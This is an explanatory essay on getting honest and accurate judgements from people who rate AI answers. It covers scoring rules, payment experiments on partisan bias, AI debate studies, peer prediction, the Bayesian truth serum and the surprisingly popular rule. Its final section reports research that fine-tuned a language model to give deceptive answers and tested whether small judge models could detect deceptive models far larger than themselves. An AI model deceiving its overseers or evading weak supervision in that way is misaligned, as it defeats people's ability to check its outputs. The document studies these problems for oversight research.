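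## Getting accurate confidence when the answer can be checked

A rater who believes that answer B has a 20% chance of being correct can enter 35% without penalty. A developer with an answer key can discourage this by paying her more the closer her probabilities are to the truth. Economists have payment formulas that, in theory, make honest reporting the best strategy. But people often respond badly to these formulas, and even a perfect one can only encourage a rater to report what she believes, which her preferences may already have influenced.

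### A payment formula that rewards honesty

The most obvious payment formula encourages raters to overstate their confidence. Suppose a developer pays a rater q dollars if an answer is correct and 1 − q dollars if it is wrong, where q is her stated probability that it is correct. If she believes the answer has a 60% chance of being correct, she expects to earn 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q dollars. This rises with q, so she expects to earn the most by claiming to be certain.

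Economists call a formula *proper* if a person who wants to maximise her expected payment does best by reporting her true probability. The best-known example is the quadratic scoring rule:

payment = 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is correct

payment = 1 − q² if the answer is wrong

If her true belief is p, her expected payment is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)[1 − q²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

Her report affects only the last term, which is zero when q = p and lowers her payment otherwise. She therefore does best by reporting her true confidence, whatever it is.

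| Reported probability | Payment if correct | Payment if wrong | Expected payment if she believes 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.75 | $0.75 | $0.75 |
| 60% | $0.84 | $0.64 | $0.76 |
| 70% | $0.91 | $0.51 | $0.75 |
| 80% | $0.96 | $0.36 | $0.72 |
| 100% | $1.00 | $0.00 | $0.60 |

Exaggerating from 60% to 80% lowers her expected payment from 76 cents to 72. The penalty is the square of the exaggeration, so adding 10 points costs only one cent per dollar of bonus, which a rater who badly wants to show her approval of B may be willing to pay. A logarithmic rule, which pays ln q if the answer is correct and ln(1 − q) if it is wrong, is also proper, but a rater who claimed certainty and was wrong would owe an infinite amount.

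Since developers have answer keys for only a few items, they would have to mix those items into ordinary work without marking them. A rater who can't tell which items will be checked has a reason to be honest about all of them.

### Explaining the incentives can make reports worse

The quadratic rule is designed for a rater who cares only about her average payment. But a report of 50% earns 75 cents whether the answer is correct or not, which may appeal to someone who dislikes risk. Suppose she values money by its square root, so that a dollar is worth only twice as much to her as 25 cents. If she believes an answer has an 80% chance of being correct, her best report is about 74%.

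The *binarised scoring rule*, which the economists Hossain and Okui published in 2013, deals with this by paying raters in chances to win a fixed prize. A report that would have earned 84 cents earns an 84% chance of winning. There are only two possible outcomes, so a rater who wants to win should maximise her chance of winning, however she feels about risk. A developer can run this without showing raters a formula. The computer draws two random numbers between 0 and 1. If the answer is correct, the rater wins when at least one number is below her report q, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − q)². If the answer is wrong, she wins when at least one number is above q.

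Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people report honestly under this rule. They told University of Pittsburgh students the chance that a computer would pick a red urn over a blue one, for example 8 in 10, and then asked them for the probability of red, so the students only had to repeat the number. All participants heard that honest answers would give them the best chance of winning an $8 prize. About 60 people took part in each version of the experiment, and the versions differed in how much else participants learned about the payments.

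| What participants saw | False reports, all items | False reports when the true chance was not 50% | …of which towards 50% | …of which towards the nearer extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning for every possible report | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3 points | 17.2 points |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9 points | 16.4 points |
| No numbers about the payments | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8 points | 10.8 points |
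| Feedback on payments, rounds 1–2 | 21.7% | 20.0% | 3.1 points | 15.4 points |
| Feedback on payments, rounds 9–10 | 34.2% | 40.6% | 8.7 points | 27.5 points |

Participants who saw how the payments worked gave about twice as many false reports as those who saw no numbers. Their false reports were off by 17 points on average, so most weren't mouse errors. Risk aversion doesn't seem to be the reason, because participants' attitudes to risk didn't predict who would misreport.

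The chances of winning make a false report look attractive. If someone knows that red has an 80% chance, lowering her report to 70% cuts her chance of winning from 96% to 91% if the urn is red, and raises it from 36% to 51% if the urn is blue. Her overall chance falls from 84% to 83% because red is four times as likely as blue, but giving up 5 points to gain 15 looks like a good deal. One participant explained that staying at 50% would win the prize 75% of the time whichever urn came up. In another version, Danz and colleagues dropped the question about beliefs and asked people to choose among the pairs of winning chances. Most still failed to choose the best pair, and they erred towards the centre.

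The feedback version doesn't fit this explanation as well as Danz and colleagues suggest. False reports increased as participants learned about the payments, but most of the increase was in reports that were too extreme. These figures come from only four rounds, so the direction of the errors is uncertain.

The pull towards 50% could mislead a developer looking for bias. Suppose raters believe the answers they like have a 70% chance of being correct and the others 50%. If seeing the payments leads them to move their reports halfway to 50%, the gap shrinks from 20 points to 10 and preferences appear to matter less, although nobody's beliefs have changed. Something like this happened when Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known study of gender and competition. Men were more overconfident than women when participants saw no numbers about the payments, but the difference disappeared when participants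 saw them.

Other common methods have similar problems. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2024), a review of such experiments by the same three economists, concludes that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage honest reports. For a labelling project, it seems best to tell raters that honest answers give them the best chance of a bonus, and to provide the formula on request. Only one of the 60 participants who saw no numbers asked for the formula.

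### What payment can and can't correct

A proper scoring rule gives a rater a reason to report her belief, but the belief itself may be biased. Let b(E, L) be the probability she privately believes, given her evidence E and her liking L, and r(E, L) the probability she reports. If a neutral rater would report honestly, the distortion defined earlier has two parts:

r(E, L) − r(E, 0) = [r(E, L) − b(E, L)] + [b(E, L) − b(E, 0)]

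The first bracket is expressive responding, if she is knowingly reporting more than she believes. The second is the effect of her preference on the belief itself, as in wishful thinking. Suppose a neutral rater would give B a 20% chance. Our rater takes both drugs and hopes they are safe together, so she believes the chance is 27%, and she enters 35% to protest against timid health advice. A bonus gives her a reason to drop the 8 points she added in protest, but not the 7 that come from hope, because she thinks 27% is right. Payment could still reduce those 7 points indirectly if it made her read more carefully.

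Experiments on political facts suggest that paying people for correct answers can remove much of their bias. In 1988, after unemployment had fallen from 7.1% to 5.5% under a Republican president, over 80% of strong Republicans but only about 30% of strong Democrats told a national survey that it had improved. In *You Cannot be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) tested whether such gaps reflect what people really believe. They asked nationally representative samples about topics such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt, and 618 people completed the survey in 2004 and 1,511 in 2008. In 2004, a randomly chosen group earned $1 for each correct answer. In 2008, a third of the sample earned $2 for each correct answer, and another third received no money but read a message stressing that the questions had right and wrong answers. Time limits made it harder to look up answers.

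Both the payments and the message significantly narrowed the gap between the parties. Prior and colleagues conclude that many people treat factual questions about the economy as opinion questions unless something motivates them not to. A developer could try the message for free.

Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs*, also paid people for admitting that they didn't know. If a correct answer earned $1 and "don't know" earned 40 cents, for example, a person should answer only if she is more than 40% sure. These small payments sharply reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers. The results also showed that people are often aware of their own lack of knowledge.

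So some of the people who gave partisan answers were probably guessing rather than hiding a firm belief. Someone who doesn't know the unemployment rate may assume it is high because the other party is in power, but think harder if paid for a correct answer. Payment therefore reduces both deliberate misreporting and lazy guessing, so a narrower partisan gap doesn't show how much of each there was. A rater who doesn't know whether two drugs interact could likewise guess that the answer she enjoyed reading is right.

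Payment has had much less effect in studies of wishful thinking. Smith, Windschitl and Crawley (2026), in *Wishful thinking in the 2020 U.S. presidential election*, cite four earlier studies, from 1966 to 2012, in which rewards for accuracy failed to reduce it. Mayraz found the same with price forecasts. Bonuses also made no clear difference to forecasts of other people's labels in a study by Jakobsen and colleagues, or to how well people corrected AI errors in *Bias in the Loop*.

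### Hopes and forecasts on the eve of an election

Smith and colleagues ran their experiment online on 2 November 2020, the day before the US presidential election between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. They analysed responses from 329 people who preferred one of the candidates, 208 of them Biden and 121 Trump. Participants earned $1 for taking part and another $1 if they correctly predicted the winner. After saying whom they preferred, a third of them went straight to the forecasting stage. Another third first imagined how the election looked to someone who preferred the other candidate, and the rest did this and also said whom that person would expect to win. In the forecasting stage, all participants read a reminder about the bonus, predicted the winner and gave each candidate's chance of winning.

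Despite the bonus, 86% of Biden's supporters and 82% of Trump's supporters predicted that their own candidate would win. People's preferences correlated at 0.63 with their stated probabilities and at 0.69 with their predictions of the winner.

Imagining the other side's view did not reduce either link. Smith and colleagues also tested whether they might have missed a worthwhile effect, and ruled out any reduction larger than a third of the effect in a study that inspired theirs, Rose and Aspiras's *To hope was to expect* (2020).

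The participants knew that preferences influence expectations, at least in other people. Among those who were asked what an opponent would expect, 93% of Biden's supporters thought a Trump supporter would predict a Trump win, and 74% of Trump's supporters thought a Biden supporter would predict a Biden win. They then made equally partisan predictions of their own. If a developer warns raters about bias, they may agree with the warning and still label as they did before.

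The experiment is weaker evidence about the effect of payment. Everyone was eligible for the bonus, so there was no unpaid group to compare with, and the link might have been stronger without the bonus. The bonus also depended only on naming the winner, so people earned nothing for stating accurate probabilities. They also lost little money by staying loyal to their candidate. A Trump supporter who privately gave Trump a 45% chance lost only 10 cents of expected income by predicting that he would win.

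### Why payment may work for facts and not for hopes

The two sets of results may differ because people had different kinds of evidence. Someone who has read the unemployment figures but prefers not to say so can recall them when there is money at stake. Voters had to forecast the election result from the news they had followed and the people they had talked to, and these may have favoured their own side. Payment can make people use the evidence they have more carefully, but it doesn't provide new evidence.

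People may also answer the two kinds of question with different motives. Unpaid survey respondents lose nothing by giving answers that favour their party, and a dollar or two for accuracy may be enough to stop them. A voter who sincerely expects her candidate to win has no reason to change her forecast, because she thinks it will earn her the bonus. However, Smith and colleagues suggest that predicting an opponent's victory can feel like a betrayal. If avoiding that feeling matters more to some voters than a dollar, they will still predict a win they don't expect.

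Questions to raters fall in between. Whether lisinopril and ibuprofen interact is a settled fact, so a pharmacist who overstates B's chances to make a point will probably stop if she is paid for accuracy. A layperson who doesn't know the fact has to guess, as the voters did, so payment may do little to make her stated confidence more accurate.

A developer could test how payment affects this bias by giving raters items with known answers and paying a random half of the raters for accurate probabilities. Suppose unpaid raters overestimate the answers they like by 12 percentage points more than the answers they dislike, and paid raters by 7 points more. Payment would then have removed 5 points of expressive responding, careless guessing or both. The other 7 could come from wishful thinking or honest mistakes. The raters shouldn't see the payment formula, because it might pull all their estimates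 towards 50%, which would also shrink the gap.

### Feedback on past answers

Paying a rater gives her no new evidence, but feedback can show her that she has been using her evidence badly. In *calibration training*, people state how likely each of their answers is to be right, learn which ones were, and adjust their later estimates. A developer with an answer key could tell a rater that only 65% of the answers she gave with 80% confidence were correct.

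She would need a fair number of items to learn anything reliable. After 20 items rated at 80%, she would have about 13 correct instead of 16, but a perfectly calibrated rater would do that badly about 9% of the time. After 60 items, she would have about 39 correct instead of 48, and a perfectly calibrated rater would do that badly less than 1% of the time.

To show a rater how her preferences distort her confidence, the developer has to give separate feedback on the answers she liked and the answers she disliked. With ordinary feedback, the rater described earlier would conclude that nothing was wrong, because her errors on the two groups cancelled out. Separate feedback doubles the number of items needed, and the developer has to ask her which answers she liked.

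Feedback should also tell raters the correct answers, not what they earned. In the version of the urn experiment without payment details, participants learned after each round which urn the computer had picked, and false reports averaged 21.7% over all ten rounds. Participants who also saw the winning chances they had earned became less honest.

Feedback may not be enough. It didn't reduce projection among Krueger and Clement's students, and many of Dreyfuss and Raux's participants kept overusing a named chatbot after receiving it. Neither experiment gave people a summary of their own calibration, which might be easier to act on than a series of separate results. No published study appears to have tried such summaries on raters of AI outputs.

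### Asking for evidence first

A developer can also have raters write down their evidence before they choose, so that they can't tailor it to their choice. For the ibuprofen answers, a rater might list the claims on which A and B disagree, write what she knows about each one, and only then give a probability.

Rose and Aspiras found some support for this in forecasts of elections and sports. People who deliberated over their forecasts thought less about who they wanted to win and more about the strengths and weaknesses of the candidates or teams. But in an experiment by Markman and Hirt, described by Smith and colleagues, people wrote about a particular team winning a college football game before they gave their expectations. The writing changed the expectations of people who supported neither team, but did not weaken the link between preference and expectation among fans. This suggests that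 asking for evidence would help merely careless raters more than those who want one answer to be right.

### Separating choosing from checking

A developer can have one person choose the better answer and a second person, who doesn't see that choice, judge whether each answer is correct. The second person then has no choice of her own to justify. If she sees only the factual claims, in plain text, an answer's warmth and bold type can't influence her either.

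Having a second person check the answers removes the distortion caused by choosing, but not the distortion caused by liking an answer. Suppose 65% of raters like B and 35% like A, and that liking an answer adds 10 points to the probability a rater gives it. When the same person chooses and checks, the chosen answer always gets an extra 10 points. When a second person checks, the two like the same answer 0.65² + 0.35² = 54.5% of the time, so the chosen answer gets an extra 5.5 points on average. This almost halves the link between choice and stated belief. But 65% of the checkers like B, so B's average probability is still too high by 0.65 × 10 = 6.5 points. To remove that bias, the developer has to hide whatever makes B likeable or find checkers who don't care about it.

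### Letting two AI systems argue

Laypeople can't check every claim, and they may trust whichever answer fits what they already believe. In AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person judges between them. Each system is meant to expose the other's errors. For example, a rater who likes B would have to read the opposing system's objection that B gives no source for its claim about the two drugs.

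Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested this on people with strong prior beliefs in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. From 650 candidates, they chose 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. These judges decided whether claims about the disease were true and stated their confidence, then decided again after three rounds of argument in which they could ask questions. In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers. The comparison condition was *consultancy*, in which a single GPT-4o argued for an answer that was wrong about half the time. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

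| Judges | Format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream | Single adviser | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical | Single adviser | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. Rahman and colleagues report that it helped mainstream judges most because they compare it with advice from a single adviser. Mainstream judges ended up 15.2 points more accurate with debate than with the single adviser, while sceptics ended up only 4.7 points more accurate, and the sceptics' difference could be chance. The difference was larger for mainstream judges because the single adviser misled them more. When it argued against a correct answer they had given, they kept that answer only 40% of the time, compared with 61% for sceptics.

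The sceptics also started out nearly as accurate as the mainstream judges, so their scepticism can't have misled them much on these claims. This makes the experiment a weak test of whether debate can overcome initial bias.

Judges' stated confidence was more accurate after debates than after consultancy, but it was still poor. Rahman and colleagues used the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). It equals 1 minus the quadratic payment, so lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancy. Since they were right 70% of the time after debates, they would have scored 0.21 by saying "70%" every time. They were most overconfident when they claimed to be more than 80% sure. Some judges may not have meant their figures as probabilities, because they reported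 confidence of 40% or less in their own choice between true and false, when even a guess has a 50% chance of being right.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a newer experiment on less politically charged topics, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people to judge claims about little-known technologies, such as whether supersonic passenger aircraft ever had a market, and arranged the groups so that about half of the judges held a false general belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while judges with a single adviser ended at about 50%.

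The 16-point gain looks large partly because the debate group started so low. If debate had only made misled judges unsure enough to guess, their accuracy would still have risen towards 50%. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, and with so few, 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing or than the single adviser's 48.8%.

After a debate, judges were more often correct when they were more confident. Across the debate and group-discussion conditions, 61% of all judgements were correct, compared with 74% of those made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. Carro and colleagues also combined several judges' verdicts into one, giving more weight to confident judges. These combined verdicts were correct 46% of the time before the debate and 65% after it. Letting judges discuss the debate with each other brought no further improvement.

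Rahman and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge debates while playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs about COVID-19. It was 78.5% accurate after the debates, more accurate than the human judges. In tests by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, although that drop could be due to chance. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that AI judges' prior beliefs played a significant role in their verdicts on subjective questions.

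These experiments selected people by what they believed and didn't measure what they wanted to be true. A sceptic who changes her mind after a debate may simply be responding to better evidence, as an impartial person with the same starting belief would. To test whether debate reduces preference-driven distortion, a researcher could run the random-bonus experiment proposed earlier with and without a debate. Rahman and colleagues' sessions took about 11 minutes each, and a thousand of them would take over 180 hours, so a developer would probably use debate only for the few answers where a mistake could hurt someone.

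## Getting accurate judgements when no answer key exists

A developer may want to know whether a long mathematical proof written by an AI system contains an error. If no expert has checked the proof, there is no answer key, and the developer can only compare a rater's answer with other raters' answers. Simply paying raters for agreeing encourages them to guess what the majority will say. Economists have designed better methods, but they depend on how raters expect others to answer, so projection can either help these methods or make them fail.

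### What an agreement bonus rewards

Suppose a developer pays a rater $1 whenever her label matches that of another randomly chosen rater. If she thinks answer A is better but expects 65% of the others to choose B, she earns 65 cents on average by choosing B and 35 cents by choosing A. A developer who drops raters for disagreeing with others too often gives them the same incentive.

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, point out that paying raters for agreeing with each other discourages them from reporting bad experiences. A buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated eBay seller will still expect the next buyer to have a good one, so a bonus for matching the next buyer's rating would give her a reason not to report it.

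Their numerical example is about a product, but it works equally well for AI answers. Half of the answers are sound and half are flawed. Raters find a sound answer acceptable 85% of the time and a flawed one 45% of the time, and everyone knows these figures. A rater who notices a problem should put the chance that the answer is sound at only 21.4%. The chance that the next rater will find it acceptable is still

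0.214 × 0.85 + 0.786 × 0.45 ≈ 54%

She therefore earns more by not reporting the problem. If other raters reason the same way, "acceptable" becomes an even safer guess, and eventually nobody reports problems.

### Peer prediction

Miller and colleagues propose paying a rater for how well her report predicts another rater's report, a method they call *peer prediction*. She reports only whether she found a problem. The developer's software then calculates how likely another rater is to find the answer acceptable, which is 54% if she reported a problem and 71% if she didn't. It compares this forecast with one other rater's report and pays her by a proper scoring rule, so a more accurate forecast raises her expected pay.

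The table shows her expected earnings per item if the other rater is honest. The peer prediction columns use the quadratic rule described earlier, with a maximum of $1.

| What she found | Agreement bonus, if she says "acceptable" | Agreement bonus, if she says "problem" | Peer prediction, if she says "acceptable" | Peer prediction, if she says "problem" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No problem | $0.71 | $0.29 | $0.79 | $0.76 |
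| A problem | $0.54 | $0.46 | $0.72 | $0.75 |

Under peer prediction, she does best by telling the truth in both rows. The advantage is only three cents, which may not outweigh a strong wish to see B win. The developer can increase the advantage by multiplying the payments, then subtract a fixed amount from each. Neither change affects which report earns the most, but raters would then sometimes lose money.

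The method works only if raters project their own reactions onto others to some extent. A rater who finds a problem has to lower her estimate of how many others will find the answer acceptable. If she ignores her own reaction and still expects 65% of them to accept it, the 71% forecast looks more accurate to her than the 54% one, and she will say "acceptable". She has a reason to be honest only if her estimate falls below about 62%, halfway between the two. Too much projection does no harm here, because a rater who thinks everyone will spot the problem has even more reason to report it. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on using AI agents for economic theory, describes the extreme case, in which a rater's payment doesn't depend on anything she privately knows, so giving the same report every time pays at least as well as honesty.

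The developer also has to know the three figures in the example, or estimate them from past ratings. Honesty is only an *equilibrium*, meaning no rater can expect to gain by lying as long as everyone else is honest. Another equilibrium is for all raters to say "acceptable" without reading anything, which earns each of them 92 cents per item, compared with an average of 78 cents when everyone is honest.

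### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Dražen Prelec published a method that doesn't require the developer to know how often raters find problems, because the raters supply predictions themselves. Under this *Bayesian truth serum*, each rater gives an answer and predicts what share of raters will give each possible answer. Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, write the score of a rater who gives answer j as

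score = ln(xⱼ / yⱼ) + α × Σₖ xₖ ln(pₖ / xₖ)

Here xⱼ is the share of raters who gave her answer, and yⱼ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share (the nth root of the product of all n predictions). pₖ is her own prediction for answer k, the sum runs over all possible answers, and α sets how much predictions count.

The first term, the *information score*, is positive if her answer turns out to be more common than people predicted. The second term penalises inaccurate predictions and is zero if she predicted every share exactly. With α = 1, all the raters' scores add up to zero.

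Suppose that 35% of raters say the AI's proof contains an error. These yes-sayers predict that 40% of raters will say yes, and the no-sayers predict 10%. The geometric means of the predictions are 16.2% for yes and 78.1% for no, so the information scores are

yes: ln(0.35 / 0.162) ≈ 0.77

no: ln(0.65 / 0.781) ≈ −0.18

The yes-sayers lose 0.01 for their slightly inaccurate prediction and the no-sayers lose 0.23 for theirs. With α = 1, each yes-sayer ends up with 0.76 and each no-sayer with −0.41, although the no-sayers are in the majority.

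A rater can't calculate these scores in advance, but she can work out which answer is likely to score well. If she has found an error, she has some evidence that others will find it too. Raters who missed it lack that evidence and will predict fewer "yes" answers, so she should expect "yes" to be more common than predicted. A rater who found no error can reason the same way about "no". Each rater therefore expects her honest answer to score best, even if she knows she is in the minority.

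This reasoning fails if raters don't project at all. They could then infer nothing from their own answers about which answer will be more common than predicted, and would have no reason to answer honestly. The reasoning also assumes that there are many raters and that they start with the same beliefs about how people tend to answer.

### The surprisingly popular answer

The truth serum pays raters, but the developer still has to turn their answers into a single label. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose choosing the answer that more people give than the raters predicted on average. They call it the *surprisingly popular* answer. For the AI's proof, the average prediction for "yes" is

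0.35 × 40% + 0.65 × 10% = 20.5%

The actual share is 35%, so "yes" wins despite being the minority answer. This makes sense if errors in proofs are easy to miss. A rater who finds an error knows that many others won't, while raters who miss it have little reason to expect anyone to report one.

Prelec and colleagues illustrate the rule with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because Philadelphia is large and famous, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who know this expect most others to say yes, and people who don't know it expect nearly everyone to say yes. The average prediction for "yes" is therefore higher than the actual share of "yes" answers, so the rule correctly picks "no".

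The proof for two possible answers is short. Let a be the share of people who vote for the correct answer, and c the share who would vote for it if it were wrong. Since people vote for an answer when their evidence favours it, a is larger than c. A rational person who gives the correct answer a probability of t will predict

t × a + (1 − t) × c

A person's prediction of the share of people who will choose the correct answer can't be more than a, the share who actually choose it, and is less than a unless she is certain that the answer is correct. Average predictions for the correct answer are therefore too low. The proof assumes that people know both a and c, the share who would choose that answer if it were wrong. For raters, this means knowing how often others catch an error when there is one and how often they report one that isn't there.

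A developer can't get the same result by asking raters how confident they are. Prelec and colleagues construct two questions on which ideal raters give identical votes and confidence, yet the correct answers differ. They model one on whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (it isn't) and the other on whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is).

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
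|---|---|---|
| Share who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Yes-sayers' confidence in their answer | 67% | 67% |
| No-sayers' confidence in their answer | 83% | 83% |
| Yes-sayers' prediction of the yes share | 86% | 50% |
| No-sayers' prediction of the yes share | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction of the yes share | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

Only the prediction rows differ between the two questions. In a labelling project, asking raters what others will say can therefore reveal something that even perfectly calibrated confidence can't.

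The rule could also correct a bias that most raters share, which neither agreement filters nor forecasts can do on their own. Suppose 65% of raters say that B is correct about ibuprofen because it sounds friendly and professional, and they expect 80% of raters to agree. The other 35% know that the drugs interact, but expect 70% to choose B. The average prediction for B is 76.5%, which is more than the 65% it gets, so the rule picks A. If the 35% had underestimated B's appeal and predicted only 30%, the average would be 62.5% and B would win.

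In Jakobsen and colleagues' experiment, the average score for the Democratic arguments was higher than forecast. That difference pointed to the correct answer if, as the researchers judged, all the texts really were arguments. But the participants gave scores rather than votes, so this isn't a proper test of the rule.

For questions of taste, a developer should simply count the votes. If 65% of users prefer B's tone and everyone expected 75% to, the surprisingly popular choice is A, even though most users prefer B.

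### When projection breaks the rule

Go back to the AI's proof and change one number. The yes-sayers, still 35% of raters, now predict that 90% will agree with them, while the no-sayers still predict 10%. The average prediction rises to

0.35 × 90% + 0.65 × 10% = 38%

Only 35% said yes, so the rule now picks "no". Nobody changed their mind about the proof, but the answer changed because the people who found an error overestimated how many others would find it. If the no-sayers predict that 10% will say yes, the rule picks "no" whenever the yes-sayers predict more than about 81%.

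Too much projection is most harmful when it is one-sided. To see why, suppose each rater's prediction puts a weight of w on her own answer (1 for yes, 0 for no) and the rest on a starting estimate m that all raters share. If x is the actual share of yes answers, then

actual share − average prediction = (1 − w) × (x − m)

The sign depends only on whether x is above m, so stronger projection doesn't change the winner if both sides project equally. The original predictions of 40% and 10% correspond to w = 0.3 and m = 14.3%. Raising w to 0.8 for everyone gives predictions of 83% and 3%, with an average of 31%. "Yes" still wins, but its margin shrinks from 14.5 points to about 4, which a few careless predictions could reverse.

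By the same formula, the surprisingly popular rule can work even without projection. If everyone predicted 14.3%, an answer chosen by 35% would still be surprisingly popular. Unlike the payment schemes, the rule only needs raters to underestimate the correct answer's share of the votes. Raters who have no idea how others will vote are less useful, because if they all predict an even split, or follow Dawes's rule for complete ignorance, the rule just picks the majority's answer.

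Projection is sometimes one-sided. In the sandwich-board experiment, only the students who refused to wear the sign were far off in predicting how many would agree. Something similar could happen with AI outputs if the raters who love a friendly answer can't imagine anyone disliking it. They would then predict too many votes for the answer, which would count against it by making its actual votes look less surprising.

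Predictions on both sides of the actual share are a warning sign for the developer. In the proof above, rational raters' predictions all err in the same direction, too high on the Philadelphia question and too low on the Columbia one. If yes-sayers predict 90%, no-sayers predict 10% and the actual share is 35%, at least one group has misjudged the others, and the developer should have the proof checked instead of trusting the rule. Even the original prediction of 40% was slightly too high by this standard, though the error did no harm.

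The truth serum is affected differently by the same mistake. It uses the geometric mean, and very low predictions reduce this more than they reduce an ordinary average. In the 90% case, "yes" stays narrowly ahead, with an information score of 0.48 against 0.44 for "no". But the yes-sayers lose 0.89 for their bad prediction, instead of 0.01, and end up with a lower total than the no-sayers. This gives them reason to predict more carefully in future, if the developer tells them why they scored lower.

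Showing raters other people's answers could reduce false consensus, but it can also undermine the surprisingly popular method. If everyone sees that 35% of the labels so far are yes, everyone can predict 35%, and neither answer will be surprisingly popular. A developer could instead tell raters how often people report errors in AI proofs generally, without showing them any votes on the proof they are judging.

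### Tests with people

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 yes-or-no items, including state capitals, trivia, photographs of skin lesions and the prices of modern artworks. The rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 items for which people also stated their confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence.

The art price judgements show how a majority vote can be less accurate than the average voter. Professionals, mostly gallery managers, judged whether each work was worth more than $30,000. Few works are, so someone unsure about a painting will sensibly guess low. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had about a 30% chance of being right, but the panel's majority had only a 10% chance. Each professional had allowed for the rarity of expensive art, so the vote counted the same fact once per person. The surprisingly popular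 rule corrected for this by accepting "expensive" with only about 25% of the votes.

The rule reduced errors by only 14% in the trivia test, compared with 48% for state capitals. The trivia result matters most for labelling because only that test used workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Their average predictions were between 40% and 60% on 81% of the items, so the predictions rarely differed enough from the vote to change the outcome.

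The questions also favoured the rule. Every state capital item named the state's largest city, which is often not the capital, and Prelec and colleagues chose the trivia so that the majority would be wrong about half the time. If a developer's raters are usually right, the rule would have fewer errors to correct.

Experiments have tested whether the Bayesian truth serum makes people more honest. In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Weaver and Prelec (2013) mainly asked people whether they recognised things. Frank and colleagues describe the earlier experiments as small, and ran much larger ones on Mechanical Turk. In one, 3,854 people flipped a coin five times in private and earned a cent for every head they reported. Some were also told that an algorithm would measure their honesty and that the third of people with the highest information scores would get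 a 50-cent bonus. Tails made up 43% of reports without the truth serum and 47% with it. If the coins were fair, people misreported about 14% of their tails as heads without the truth serum and 6% with it.

The improvement may be due more to the threat of an honesty test than to the formula. People in the coin experiment never saw their scores. Since everyone knows that coins are fair, a person can't learn anything about other people's flips from her own, so in theory she has no special reason to report it truthfully. Frank and colleagues accept that the threat alone might explain the improvement. In a similar experiment with dice, a third group saw the score for each option as they answered. Their reports of individual rolls were slightly closer to what fair dice would produce, but didn't differ significantly from those of people who had only heard about the algorithm. Higher pay without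 the truth serum didn't make people more honest in either experiment.

All the participants in these experiments were tempted to skew their answers in the same direction, to earn more money. Frank and colleagues say the truth serum still needs testing on people with opposing motives, such as Democrats and Republicans answering a polarised question. Raters who like different answers also have opposing motives.

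The test closest to ordinary labelling is a 2011 experiment in which Aaron Shaw, John Horton and Daniel Chen paid online workers to analyse a website's content under various social and financial incentives. Workers were more accurate when they had to think about how their peers would answer and could earn or lose money by it. The truth serum was one such scheme, but simply penalising disagreement also improved accuracy. Perhaps careful workers could expect each other to find the right answer to most of the questions, so guessing the majority answer and answering honestly would usually give the same result. Penalising disagreement should do worse on questions where the majority is likely to be wrong.

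### Applications to AI outputs

Recent work applies these methods to answers written by AI systems, with AI systems also doing the predicting. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, have several language models answer the same question. A separate and often much smaller model then estimates how likely one model's answer is, first without and then with another model's answer to look at. The second model's score is

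ln P(first answer | second answer) − ln P(first answer)

If seeing the second answer raises the estimated probability of the first from 20% to 30%, the second model scores ln(0.3/0.2) ≈ 0.41. The idea is that a well-informed answer helps predict other answers, including mistaken ones, much as someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will make mistakes.

Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. Training it to favour answers with high peer prediction scores then restored most of the lost accuracy. The model that calculated the scores had only 135 million parameters. Using a model about 50 times that size to judge the answers directly worked less well.

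In the evaluation tests, direct judging did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the size of the judge. Peer prediction still worked when the deceptive models were over 100 times the judge's size. This is promising for developers evaluating a system that knows more than its raters, but the tests used no human raters. In the training experiment, only one of the four models that supplied answers had instructions to deceive. If all the models shared a mistake, it would also make their answers predict each other, so the method could reward it.

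*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses the truth serum's score as a training reward. It calculates the shares from groups of 64 responses. Each response counts towards the shares used to score it, which slightly distorts its score. Prelec's original paper includes a second formula for small groups, which avoids this by leaving the two respondents being compared out of the shares.

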